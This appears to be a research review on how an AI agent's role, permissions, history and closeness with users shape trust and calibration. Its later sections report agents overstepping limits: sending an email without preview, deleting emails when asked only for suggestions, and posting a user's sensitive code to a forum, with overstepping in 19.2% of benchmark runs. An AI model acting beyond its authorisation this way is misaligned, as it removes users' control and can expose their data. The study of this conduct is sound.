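# How the relationship between user and AI agent shapes trust in what the agent does on its own

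## Trust, autonomy and calibration: the ideas needed

An AI agent is a software system or robot that chooses and takes actions towards a goal, rather than only answering questions. Agents edit files, run commands, send messages and move objects, sometimes without asking first. How much people trust them to act on their own depends partly on how well they work and partly on whether people see them as tools, assistants, teammates or companions. Researchers study this trust mainly in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), robotics and, more recently, work on agents built from large language models. They mostly judge trust by its calibration, meaning whether a user trusts the agent about as much as it deserves.

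Suppose a user asks an agent to deal with a message from a supplier, expecting to see a draft. The agent writes a good reply and sends it. One user is pleased that the job is done, while another is alarmed, even after reading the reply and finding nothing wrong with it. Both got the same email, so its quality cannot explain the difference. The second reaction is common enough. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 students used an agent that sent an email without a preview, and all 20 objected to the missing step, although most thought the email adequate or good. To explain the two reactions, we need some distinctions that people blur in everyday talk about trusting AI.

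### Autonomy and agency

Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does without a person's approval. It is a property of the system and largely a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for particular jobs. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant lets the agent lead the planning and the work over long stretches. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs a sign-off, and may set the conditions for that in advance. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency stop. The alarmed user in the email case expected to be at least an approver but had only an observer's control over what the agent sent.

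An agent's capability is separate from its autonomy, since a very capable agent can stop for approval at every step and a poor one can run unsupervised. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, distinguishes the two because a benchmark score doesn't measure how much involvement an agent requires from its user, so evaluators have to measure that separately.

Agency has a less settled meaning. In some engineering papers, including *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), it means the range of tools and actions available to a system, so an agent that has broad access but keeps checking back with the user has high agency and low autonomy. Researchers who study how people perceive robots use the word for the intentions and decision-making that people attribute to a machine. This second meaning is the useful one for questions of trust.

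A robot's autonomy can change without changing how much agency people perceive in it, and neither one determines how people behave. *Autonomy, Agency, and Trust*, by Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, reports a study in which 33 people did tasks with Pepper, a humanoid robot that was presented as either autonomous or remotely controlled. The tasks included an identity check, feeding a cat and a Sudoku. The framing changed how sincere the robot seemed, but it did not consistently predict whether people's actions showed trust in it. Fallahi and colleagues still argue that perceived agency is the main link between autonomy and trust. Work by Trafton and colleagues supports this view, since giving a robot more latitude to decide raised both perceived agency and trust. Fallahi and colleagues' own study offers little support for the idea, but with 33 participants it is also weak evidence against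 it.

### What trust rests on

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to the agent's actions in the expectation that they will turn out well. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is the source of this definition, adapted here from its original setting of managers and employees. The original adds that the willingness holds "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" the other party, which excludes much that looks like trust. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish any misconduct. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody wants to bring that boss bad news. Similarly, a user who lets an agent act freely in a test account where nothing can go wrong has not yet shown trust in it.

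A user relies on an agent by accepting its work, delegating tasks to it or leaving what it does unchecked. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), still the standard review in human factors, describes a sequence in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention shapes behaviour. Reliance is the behaviour. Lee and See define trust as the attitude, whereas Mayer and colleagues define it as the willingness to act, which belongs to the intention step. The two definitions are closer than they look, since a person can weigh the attitude against the risk at hand and so become willing or not.

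The gap between trust and behaviour causes more trouble in practice. A user with forty messages to answer may leave an agent unchecked without trusting it much, and an operator who trusts a machine may have no time to switch it on. Fallahi and colleagues cite an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot's errors changed how much trust people reported but did not always change whether they followed its instructions. Counting clicks on "accept" and using a questionnaire can therefore produce different results without either being wrong.

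Mayer and colleagues name three perceived qualities as grounds for trust. Ability is competence within a particular domain, so someone excellent at technical analysis may still be the wrong person to approach an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit in it, as a mentor does for a protégé. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Each can be high while the others are low. For example, a kind mentor who does not know how the company works can damage a protégé's career. In the email case, the alarmed user doubts the agent's integrity rather than its ability, if integrity includes respect for the user's authorisation, as Pochampally and colleagues hold.

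Lee and See divide the information a user has about a machine into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does, including its record so far. Process is how it operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they intended it for the present use. Lee and See match performance to ability, process to integrity and purpose to benevolence.

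Perceived intent, the goal or motive a user reads into an agent's behaviour, enters the two accounts at different points. Mayer and colleagues include it from the start, since their definition of trust covers only a party that seems to act "with volition", and benevolence is itself a judgement of motive. Lee and See attribute the intentions to the designers. Automation has none of its own but embodies theirs, which the user learns or guesses as information about its "purpose". Lee and See add that people still impute motives to machines, and do so more as the machines grow sophisticated and take on human features such as speech. People also reason from what a system did to how it must work, and from there to what it must be for, so a single sent email can become a belief about motive. From that one email, a pleased user infers a helper meant to spare people work, while an alarmed user infers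 a product built to finish tasks whether or not anybody has agreed, though neither has observed a purpose.

The two lists do not fully match on one point. People know something of each other's trust and adjust to it, but Lee and See find no such symmetry between people and machines. They describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some handed it to an automatic controller, while others handed it to the same controller but believed it was another operator. Participants who thought others saw them as untrustworthy delegated more to the supposed human. Delegation to the automation did not depend on this belief, and it followed participants' trust more closely. Since the same controller ran the pump in both conditions, the difference has to come from whether participants believed their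 partner was a human or a machine. A possible reason is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but are solely responsible when they work with a machine.

Hoff and Bashir's model sorts trust into three layers by its sources on the user's side. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes these as dispositional, situational and learned trust. Dispositional trust is a person's stable tendency to trust automation. It exists before any contact with a given system and varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances at the time, such as a driver's confidence in their own skill, the weather, or whether the car is overtaking. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* divides it into an initial part, formed before use, and a dynamic part, which forms during use and changes with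 experience.

People with a trusting disposition may be less likely to overtrust automation. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

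### The four parts of a human-agent relation

A human-agent relation is what connects a particular user to a particular agent, and it has four parts.

An agent's role is what it is meant to be for the user. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) observe in *The User-In-Context Framework* that people use the same kind of chatbot as a tool, companion, coach or collaborator. A role creates expectations before the agent has done anything, as human roles do. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom people trust without knowing them individually because of the training and regulation behind the title. Such trust is fragile because it can collapse when something abnormal happens and the role's assurances no longer hold.

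Permission is what the user has allowed the agent to do. It sets the authorisation boundary between actions the user would have approved and actions they would not. Users often leave much of this boundary unstated. For example, "Deal with this" may or may not include permission to send a message, and the user may find out only after the agent has acted.

History consists of the agent's successes and failures with this user, the user's corrections, and whatever the agent remembers of them. Most learned trust comes from this history. Closeness is the warmth or attachment the user feels toward the agent. Closeness and history often grow together, but someone can use a scheduling agent every day for three years and feel nothing for it, while someone else becomes attached to a companion chatbot within weeks.

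The two users of the email agent could differ on any of these. The pleased one may think of the agent as an assistant with the authority to act, may have told it last month to stop asking about routine replies, or may have watched it handle fifty suppliers without trouble. The alarmed one may have opened it that morning thinking of it as a writing tool. Feeling close to the agent could make its acting without asking seem either thoughtful or like a betrayal. The pleased user's calm is well founded if they really did give that standing instruction, but not if it comes only from the agent's friendly manner. Their reaction would look the same in both cases.

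### Calibration, worked through with numbers

Trust is a state of the user, trustworthiness is a property of the agent, and calibration is the match between them. Overtrust is trusting the agent more than its trustworthiness warrants, and undertrust is trusting it less. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and gave up much of the benefit of automation.

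In a hypothetical case, an agent gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and three users each decide which to accept. User C cannot tell which answers are right and accepts 80 at random, so the figures for C are expected values.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 74 | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| All answers accepted (of 100) | 90 | 80 | 80 |
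| Rate of accepting wrong answers | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Rate of rejecting right answers | 7.5% | 5% | 20% |

User A over-relies on the agent. A rejects few right answers, but only because A accepts nearly everything, including 80% of the wrong ones. B and C each accept 80% of answers from an agent that is right 80% of the time, so their overall acceptance rates match its accuracy. But B accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, while C accepts 80% of both, so C's acceptance gives no information about whether an answer is right.

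C's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. They keep this separate from calibration in the narrow sense of a correct overall level of trust. They add specificity, which can be functional (trusting the agent's drafting more than its decision to send) or temporal (trusting it less today because today's task is unfamiliar). Later writers often use "calibration" to cover all of this, and in that broad sense B is well calibrated but C is not. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) defines the aim as users recognising when a system is reliable and when it is not, and adapting to that, rather than reporting more or less trust overall. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these concepts, likewise ties appropriate reliance to telling correct advice from incorrect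 and acting on the difference.

C matches the average but would almost always do better with a blanket policy, either accepting everything or rejecting everything. Suppose rejecting a right answer does one unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does *k* units. Accepting everything then does 20*k* units of harm, rejecting everything does 80, and C's policy does 16*k* + 16. C would do better to accept everything when *k* is below 4 and to reject everything when it is above 4. At exactly 4, all three policies do 80 units of harm. B's policy does 4*k* + 4 units, less than either blanket policy for any *k* from just over a quarter to just under 19. A's does 16*k* + 6, which is less than both only when *k* is between 1.5 and about 4.6. For an email that nobody can recall, *k* may well be far above that range.

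*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and treats the ability to tell the AI's signals apart as a separate matter. It then estimates how much a person loses by relying on the AI too much or too little, and how much by failing to tell its signals apart, compared with the payoff a rational decision-maker would expect in the same task. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) notes that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way, for example by how often users agree with the AI and follow it. That measure alone would not distinguish user B from user C.

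Even the full table would overstate what an experimenter can know, because accepting a right answer shows reliance only if the user would otherwise have done something else. For this reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) records each participant's own first decision and draws no conclusion about reliance when that decision matched the AI's. If A had independently reached 60 of the 74 right answers that A accepted, only the other 14 help show whether A relies on the agent. The method suits advice better than action, because an agent that sends an email without being asked gives the user no chance to make a first decision that could be recorded.

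### Agents that change with their users

Lee and See plot trust against the automation's capability, with good calibration on the diagonal, where the two match. This works well for an autopilot because, although the pilot's trust can change and the autopilot's capability can vary with conditions, the pilot's habits do not alter the autopilot. Fabes and colleagues stress that an agent that remembers does adapt to its user, whose behaviour helps make the chatbot at interaction 500 meaningfully different from the one at interaction 10. They think research on trust in automation explains part of how people respond but misses this mutual influence. Human factors researchers had begun to change their approach for related reasons before language-model agents arrived. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, trace a move from studying human-automation interaction to studying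 teams of people and autonomous systems, where the social factors known from human teams may matter.

Learned trust can become outdated because it is based on the agent's record, and part of that record may predate changes to the agent. Users make some of these changes themselves, but Fabes and colleagues also mention silent model updates, which can alter an agent without the user knowing. If the agent in the example improves to 90 right answers in 100 and B still accepts 80, B must now be rejecting at least 10 right answers, even though B has not changed.

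Benk and Sokol raise a deeper objection. Calibration needs a stable reference point, but an AI system may change the beliefs, preferences or goals by which its user judges it. Calibration also needs a fixed set of options and a fixed standard for a good outcome, both known to everyone involved. In their example, a hiker at a fork in the trail asks an AI system for advice. The system correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one, but that path has no trees, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and is injured. Whether the hiker should have trusted the system has a clear answer if the hiker was asking only about distance, but hardly any if the question was about the hike as a whole. Benk and Sokol call well-defined problems "small-world" and open-ended ones "large-world", and argue that researchers have carried calibration over from small-world to large-world problems without checking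 that it fits.

Benk and Sokol argue that calibration mathematics of the kind Guo and colleagues supply works because somebody has already settled the decision problem, so better mathematics alone is not enough. The 100-case example fits their argument, since it starts with 80 answers already counted as right. For the email, "right" has to cover both whether the reply was well written and whether the agent should have sent it. Only the user can answer the second question, and perhaps differently next month. But their argument is about the scope of calibration, which they say is valuable for well-defined problems. Many questions about an agent are well defined, including whether it has stayed within a permission that the user has put into words.

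Adapting to a user can also make the user worse at spotting an agent's errors, even when the agent's accuracy stays the same. Suppose B catches wrong answers mainly because they don't sound like something B would write. After the agent learns B's style, it is still right 80 times in 100, but its errors now sound like B too, and B starts accepting 16 of the 20 wrong answers.

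## How the agent's role shapes the intentions users see in it

The two users of the email agent may have disagreed about it before it sent anything, because one was using it as a writing tool and the other as an assistant. That difference could lead to trust or distrust in three steps. The role creates expectations, the user relies on those expectations to infer a motive for what the agent does, and the motive makes further independent action look safe or risky. Researchers have mostly tested these steps one at a time, in short online experiments. The data support some of the steps reasonably well but contain little evidence for others.

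### What people expect from a role

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it has to change the topic and suggests looking for help elsewhere. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) argues that how people judge this reply depends heavily on the chatbot's role. If the chatbot's job is to screen people for mental health problems, the reply looks like a fault, and the user might well complain. The same reply looks like a reasonable limit when it comes from a maths tutor or a financial adviser, and the user may even feel embarrassed for raising the subject.

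Their explanation comes from a theory that human relationships serve up to four cooperative functions. Care means helping someone because they need it, without expecting anything in particular back. Transaction means exchanging benefits and keeping track of who owes what. Hierarchy coordinates people with unequal authority, and mating covers finding and keeping sexual partners. Each type of relationship calls for some of these functions and rules out others, more or less strongly. Friends owe each other care and usually avoid keeping track of favours. A boss may give orders to an employee, who works for pay, but neither should flirt with the other. Earp and colleagues call these patterns relational norms, and people judge behaviour by them. For example, a parent who doesn't feed a hungry child has done something much worse than a restaurant owner who doesn't feed a hungry person without money.

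The same reasoning applies to an agent that tells a user their essay isn't good enough to hand in. A tutor has the standing to judge a student's work, so a tutoring agent that kept quiet would be failing at its job. An assistant that the user asked to fix the footnotes has no such standing, and the remark may seem presumptuous. The remark is acceptable from a friend if it comes from concern, so a user who thinks of the agent as a friend has more reason to wonder about its motive.

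Earp and colleagues report data supporting the theory for human relationships. In a US sample, the norms for each type of relationship predicted moral judgements of behaviour within it better than genetic relatedness, social closeness or interdependence did. For AI, the researchers offer predictions rather than data, and they give reasons why the norms might not carry over. If current AI systems feel nothing, as the researchers assume, an agent has no welfare for the user to care about and gains nothing from a fair exchange. It may also never have legitimate authority over a person. But they argue that users' judgements depend on what users believe about an agent, or are willing to pretend. For example, someone may comfort a chatbot that reports feeling sad, whether or not it has feelings.

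Even among humans, what people expect of a role varies by place and over time. Neighbours in a rural Chinese farming community may look after one another without keeping track of favours, while neighbours in a city apartment block may owe each other very little. Patients used to expect doctors to decide for them and now more often expect to share the decision. People will probably disagree at least as much about what an "AI companion" owes them, since that role is only a few years old.

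An agent's behaviour can also be weaker evidence of motive than the same behaviour from a human. When a friend spends an evening listening to someone's troubles, it suggests that they care, because their time is limited. Earp and colleagues point out that an AI system's time and attention are far less scarce, so it gives up less by helping and its help is a weaker signal. A user who interprets an agent's patience as they would a friend's will therefore overestimate how much it shows that the agent cares about them.

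A company provides the agent in most of these roles, which makes motives even harder to judge. Earp and colleagues compare the arrangement to hiring a nanny, who has a caring relationship with the child and a commercial one with the parents. But the parents care about the child for the child's own sake, and would try to make the loss easier for the child if they had to let the nanny go. The provider of an AI companion has a commercial reason to keep the user engaged and no comparable concern for the user's welfare. It also controls how the agent behaves. After an update to the companion app Replika, the companions stopped returning sexual advances, and some users said the change had harmed them.

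Lee and See attribute the intentions behind automation to its designers, but a role such as friend or partner presents users with a character instead. If the character does a user a favour, the user may feel a need to return it with money or personal data, which go to the company. Earp and colleagues see a dilemma in reminding users of this commercial arrangement. Frequent reminders may leave users feeling that their companion doesn't care about them, but without reminders, users may come to believe that it has their best interests at heart and disclose more than they otherwise would. Reminders seem better for calibrating trust, because the character's apparent motives don't limit what the company does next. The problem is smaller when someone runs an open model on their own computer, because the provider then has little or no continuing control.

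### Tool or teammate

Research on work with machines usually contrasts tools with teammates. Wynne and Lyons (2018) proposed six dimensions on which a person may see a machine as more or less of a teammate. Two of them are how capable it seems of acting on its own and how benevolent or altruistic its intentions seem. The others are how much the person and the machine depend on each other to get the task done, how much the machine builds a relationship beyond the task, how rich its communication is, and how well its picture of the work matches the person's. Because perceived intent is part of what "teammate" means in this research, finding that people attribute good intentions to the machines they regard as teammates would not be a discovery.

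To measure the six dimensions, researchers wrote 65 statements and asked 232 people online to apply them to the most advanced technology they used at work or in daily life. Participants rated each statement from 1 to 5, and their average ratings were near the middle of the scale. The researchers then dropped 16 statements that fitted poorly with the rest. The statements about benevolent intent had the highest internal consistency, at 0.91 out of a possible 1. People can evidently give consistent answers about whether a machine means well, but this result doesn't show whether those answers affect what they do with it.

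Calling an AI a teammate may not be enough to make people see it as one. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) asked about 150 people to imagine a working day in recruitment or science with an AI described as either a tool or a teammate. The participants then rated the AI on a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate). The average rating was 27.7 for the tool description and 30.6 for the teammate description, a difference well within chance. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that the two descriptions were too similar, partly because the teammate version left out emotion. They also cite experiments in which an agent's behaviour did change how people saw it. In one, by Tokadlı and Dorneich, an AI that gave cues for its actions within the work environment seemed more like a teammate than one that ran separately on a screen.

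Although the label had not produced people's view of the AI, the more they saw it as a teammate, the more they trusted it (r = 0.60). Seeing it as a tool was unrelated to trust (r = −0.01). Part of the teammate correlation comes from the trust questionnaire itself, which included the statement that the AI acts in the person's best interests. That is a judgement of intent, and someone who sees the AI as a teammate is likely to agree with it. People who already trusted the imagined AI may also have been more willing to call it a teammate. Ratings of the AI as a tool and as a teammate correlated at only −0.21, so people could see the same AI as both.

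### Three ways of explaining what an agent did

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances that a person can take towards a complex system. The person can explain its behaviour by the mechanisms that cause it (the physical stance), by what the system is for (the design stance), or by treating it as an agent with intentions of its own (the intentional stance). For example, a user can explain an email that an agent sent in all three ways. The email went out because a language model assigned a high probability to a command that sends messages, because the product exists to complete tasks, or because the agent wanted to help. After a bad outcome, a user who takes the physical stance will look for a malfunction, one who takes the design stance will wonder whether this was the right product for the job, and one who takes the intentional stance will ask whether the agent meant well.

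*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Each video ran under five minutes and was shown to a different group of US adults who knew little about AI. The machine video explained how a language model predicts the next word. The tool video covered what language models are useful for and how to get good answers from them. The companion video presented them as social partners and compared talking to one with talking to a caring friend. A fourth group watched nothing. All 470 participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

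| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | All other groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 | 0.53 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 | 0.53 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.02 |
| All capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 | 0.36 |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 | 0.47 |

The overall gap of 0.36 points is a small to medium effect, a little over 0.4 standard deviations judging by the width of the confidence intervals. It remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn some conclusions of their own. It appeared again nine months later in a new sample of 604 people. In their analysis, "having intentions" belongs to the emotional group, together with free will, beliefs and self-awareness. Companion viewers' average rating for that group was 2.15, close to the bottom of the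 scale, so on the whole they still doubted that language models have such capacities, though less firmly than the other participants did.

The videos differed in more than the role they described. The companion video called language models "social and intelligent beings" and showed a robot where the other videos showed a box. Part of the effect may therefore come from the direct claim that these systems understand people, rather than from their role as companions. That would fit with the findings of Hoffmann and colleagues, whose much less emotional descriptions had no effect. The machine and tool videos did not lower people's ratings below those of the group that had watched nothing. Explaining next-word prediction therefore did not reduce belief in machine minds, perhaps because most people had little such belief to begin with.

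A user who now thinks the email agent can have intentions might conclude that it wanted to help or that it wanted to get its own way. Tsumura and Yamada (2024), in *Changing human's impression of empathy from agent by verbalizing agent's position*, came closer to testing whether people see a particular motive in an agent. They showed 564 people a short silent video in which a robot introduced itself in writing as a learning-support agent and ended by describing itself as either a cooperative partner or a competitor. Viewers of the cooperative version thought the robot more capable of empathy, but only by about 1.3 points on a scale from 12 to 60, and the difference accounted for less than 1% of the variation in their answers.

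The robot's announcement had no effect on trust, which averaged 49.7 on a scale from 11 to 77 in both groups, even though people might be expected to distrust a self-declared competitor. The viewers did no task with the robot and had nothing to lose to it, so they had little reason to care whether it was competing with them. Tsumura and Yamada suggest that trust may depend on the ability an agent shows when it does something.

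### Which abilities people trust

Viewers of the companion video were more inclined to see a mind in language models, but that was not enough to make them the most trusting. Viewers of the tool video reported the most trust in the models' results, at 4.77 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for companion viewers. Tool viewers may have trusted the models more because their video gave practical advice. They rated their confidence in getting language models to do what they want at 5.39, compared with 4.70 among people who watched no video.

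In the follow-up, Chen and colleagues also measured people's behavior by giving each participant eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. A fictional system called Theta answered each question and gave an explanation. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves, with all four combinations included. People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time. The videos made almost no difference, with rates in the four groups ranging from 74.4% to 76.6%.

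The machine video changed how people responded to contradictions. Across all participants, agreement with Theta fell from 85.2% when its explanation was consistent to 62.3% when it was not. The drop was larger among machine viewers, from 87.3% to 57.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of language models as machines may help users stay vigilant. Noticing contradictions is normally useful, but it could not make anyone more accurate in this experiment, because consistent answers were wrong just as often as inconsistent ones. Machine viewers rejected more of the self-contradicting answers, half of which were right, and nothing suggests that they became warier of wrong answers that sounded coherent. They were more selective than user C in the earlier example, but no closer to user B's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

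People who credited language models with more thinking ability agreed with Theta more. Each additional point on the cognitive scale went with about 18% higher odds of giving Theta's answer, while ratings of emotional capacities did not predict agreement. The small size of this association may explain why the companion video had no visible effect on reliance. If the video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point, as in the first sample, and those ratings cause reliance, agreement would rise by only one or two percentage points, and each group's figure had a margin of error of about five. Using Theta also reversed some of the videos' effect on ratings. Companion viewers who answered the questions before rating language models gave them 5.41 for cognitive capacities, compared with 5.83 among those who rated them first.

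*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) found a similar split between thinking and feeling. Its 410 US participants rated ChatGPT on ten mental states to do with intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten to do with experience, such as fear and happiness. On scales from 1 to 100, intelligence averaged 59 and experience 12. Participants also judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice, and could then change their own. The advice really came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the people receiving it. Participants switched in 58% of the cases where the advice contradicted them.

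People who rated ChatGPT's intelligence higher took its advice more often. Among those who attributed almost no experience to it, an intelligence rating 25 points higher went with taking about 8 percentage points more of the advice. People who attributed more experience to it took its advice slightly less often. The coefficients for experience (−1.04) and intelligence (0.31) are not comparable, because the statistical model lets each rating alter the effect of the other. The −1.04 applies to someone who attributes almost no intelligence to ChatGPT, and the effect is probably weaker for everyone else. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people treat knowledge and memory as signs of accuracy, and may see an emotional AI as biased or unpredictable.

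Participants also rated whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences, and 43% gave the lowest possible answer. Those who gave higher ratings said they trusted its advice more in general (r = 0.25). Yet they did not take the advice more often, and if anything took it slightly less (r = −0.10). The Bayesian analysis favoured no relation over a positive one by about 50 to 1.

Stated trust and behaviour could differ for several reasons. People who attributed consciousness to ChatGPT tended to attribute both intelligence and experience to it, and these have opposite relations to taking advice, so their effects may cancel out. Someone asked about trust in general may also be thinking about whether ChatGPT is well disposed towards them, which is irrelevant to whether Colombia has more people than Germany. Stated trust in the advice on countries was less related to attributed consciousness (r = 0.11)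 and matched behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.58 compared with 0.41 for trust in general. Colombatto and colleagues add that people may say they trust an agent but still act more cautiously, particularly when it is unfamiliar or non-human.

The study is correlational, so it can't show that attributing intelligence to an agent makes people take its advice. Other differences between people may explain both. For instance, frequent users of digital assistants such as Siri took more advice, while frequent users of social chatbots such as Replika took less and attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT. The task may also matter. Colombatto and colleagues expect that a capacity for emotion could be an advantage for an agent giving advice about relationships or mental health.

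Following the advice more often also did not reflect well-calibrated trust. Participants' accuracy barely changed, from 62.7% before seeing the advice to 63.1% afterwards. Those who received more accurate advice did not follow it more often, and participants were no more sceptical in the second half of the task than in the first. Attributing more intelligence to the source was therefore associated with greater reliance on advice that was no more accurate than participants' own judgments.

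### Human and artificial partners

The differences between a tool, a teammate and a companion are much smaller than the difference between a machine and a person. If beliefs about a partner's intentions strongly affected trust, comparing humans with machines should show it. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial partner that performed equally well. Differences are given as Hedges' g, measured in standard deviations, and a negative value means a lower score for the artificial partner.

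| Response | Difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity for intentional action | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Responsibility for outcomes | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Trust that people reported | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Trust in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |

People saw artificial partners as much less capable of acting intentionally than humans, but relied on them and took risks on them about as much. The Bayesian analysis strongly favoured no difference in behaviour, but the evidence on self-reported trust was too ambiguous to rule out a modest preference for humans. The estimates for perceived intent and trust come from partly different sets of studies, so they do not track both in the same people. They still weigh against the idea that people need to see a partner as having intentions before they will rely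 on it. Whether a partner is human or artificial also seems to explain little about the average level of trust when performance is equal.

Earp and colleagues left open whether human norms carry over to AI. Based on the meta-analysis, norms about what people owe a partner seem to carry over only in part. People were less generous and helpful towards artificial partners than towards human ones (g = −0.65), for example sharing less money with them in economic games. They also showed less moral concern, including less guilt. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people give agents much the same practical value as humans but value them less in their own right.

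Although the average was near zero, reported trust varied a good deal from study to study, and about 77% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. The artificial partners ranged from simple rule-based programs to recent generative AI, and in some studies a person was secretly operating the machine. The setting also affected how much intention people saw. People rated artificial partners 1.25 standard deviations lower than humans on the capacity for intentional action when they interacted face to face. When they interacted through a computer, as most people do with chatbots and email agents, the gap was 0.37 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

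People can also trust two partners equally for different reasons. In the pasteurisation experiment, feeling distrusted by others affected only how much people delegated to a supposed human. Average trust could therefore be equal for both partners even though different things would change people's trust in each.

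## How users judge actions they did not ask for

When an agent does something its user did not ask for, the user has to judge both whether the result is good and whether the agent was entitled to act. A good result is evidence of ability, in Mayer and colleagues' sense, while keeping to what the user has permitted is evidence of integrity. An action can raise the user's opinion of the agent's ability but lower their opinion of its integrity, so even a correct action can reduce trust.

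*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few emails. Emily checks and finds that the deleted emails were promotions, so she has lost nothing important. But she now knows that the agent may treat a request for suggestions as permission to delete, and she can't tell from its skill at spotting junk mail what else it will treat as permission. Because this is her work inbox, she may also have to answer for what the agent does.

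Zhang and colleagues tested how often agents go beyond what the user authorised, whether or not harm follows. They developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of overstepping. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it and a list of actions that the instruction does not authorise. The researchers scored completion and overstepping separately, because an agent can complete a task and overstep in the same run. In one task, the user wants help with a compilation error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix, but it also posts some of the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

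Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four language models. This rate does not show how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the tasks came from cases in which agents had already gone wrong. More reasoning effort made almost no difference. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% when they did not, perhaps partly because the simulated user refused any unauthorised action that an agent proposed.

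On matched tasks, agents exceeded their permission about as often when the action did direct harm (17.9%) as when it did not (20.8%). A user who judges an agent only by its results will therefore miss many of the times it oversteps, and may come to overtrust it.

### The OpenClaw study

Pochampally and colleagues studied how people react when an agent acts without checking first. Their 20 participants were computer science undergraduates who all knew ChatGPT but had little experience with agents. Each spent about 45 minutes with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The study used made-up documents and a test email account.

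Every student did the same five tasks with OpenClaw, in the same order. OpenClaw found a tuition deadline in a folder of documents, drafted and sent an email to a professor, compared three internship offers, planned a two-day schedule, and checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students gave seven ratings and described what was most confusing or risky about it.

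| Average rating (1 to 5) | Find deadline | Send email | Compare offers | Plan schedule | Check submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 4.80 | 3.70 | 4.70 | 4.30 | 4.80 |
| Trust | 3.90 | 3.10 | 3.95 | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| Need for supervision | 2.05 | 2.60 | 2.10 | 2.15 | 2.35 |
| Usefulness | 4.30 | 3.45 | 4.35 | 4.05 | 4.25 |
| Knowing what it would do | 4.00 | 3.20 | 3.50 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
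| Wanting it to ask first | 2.85 | 4.65 | 2.50 | 2.55 | 2.40 |
| Wanting to check the result | 3.45 | 3.80 | 3.65 | 3.15 | 3.35 |

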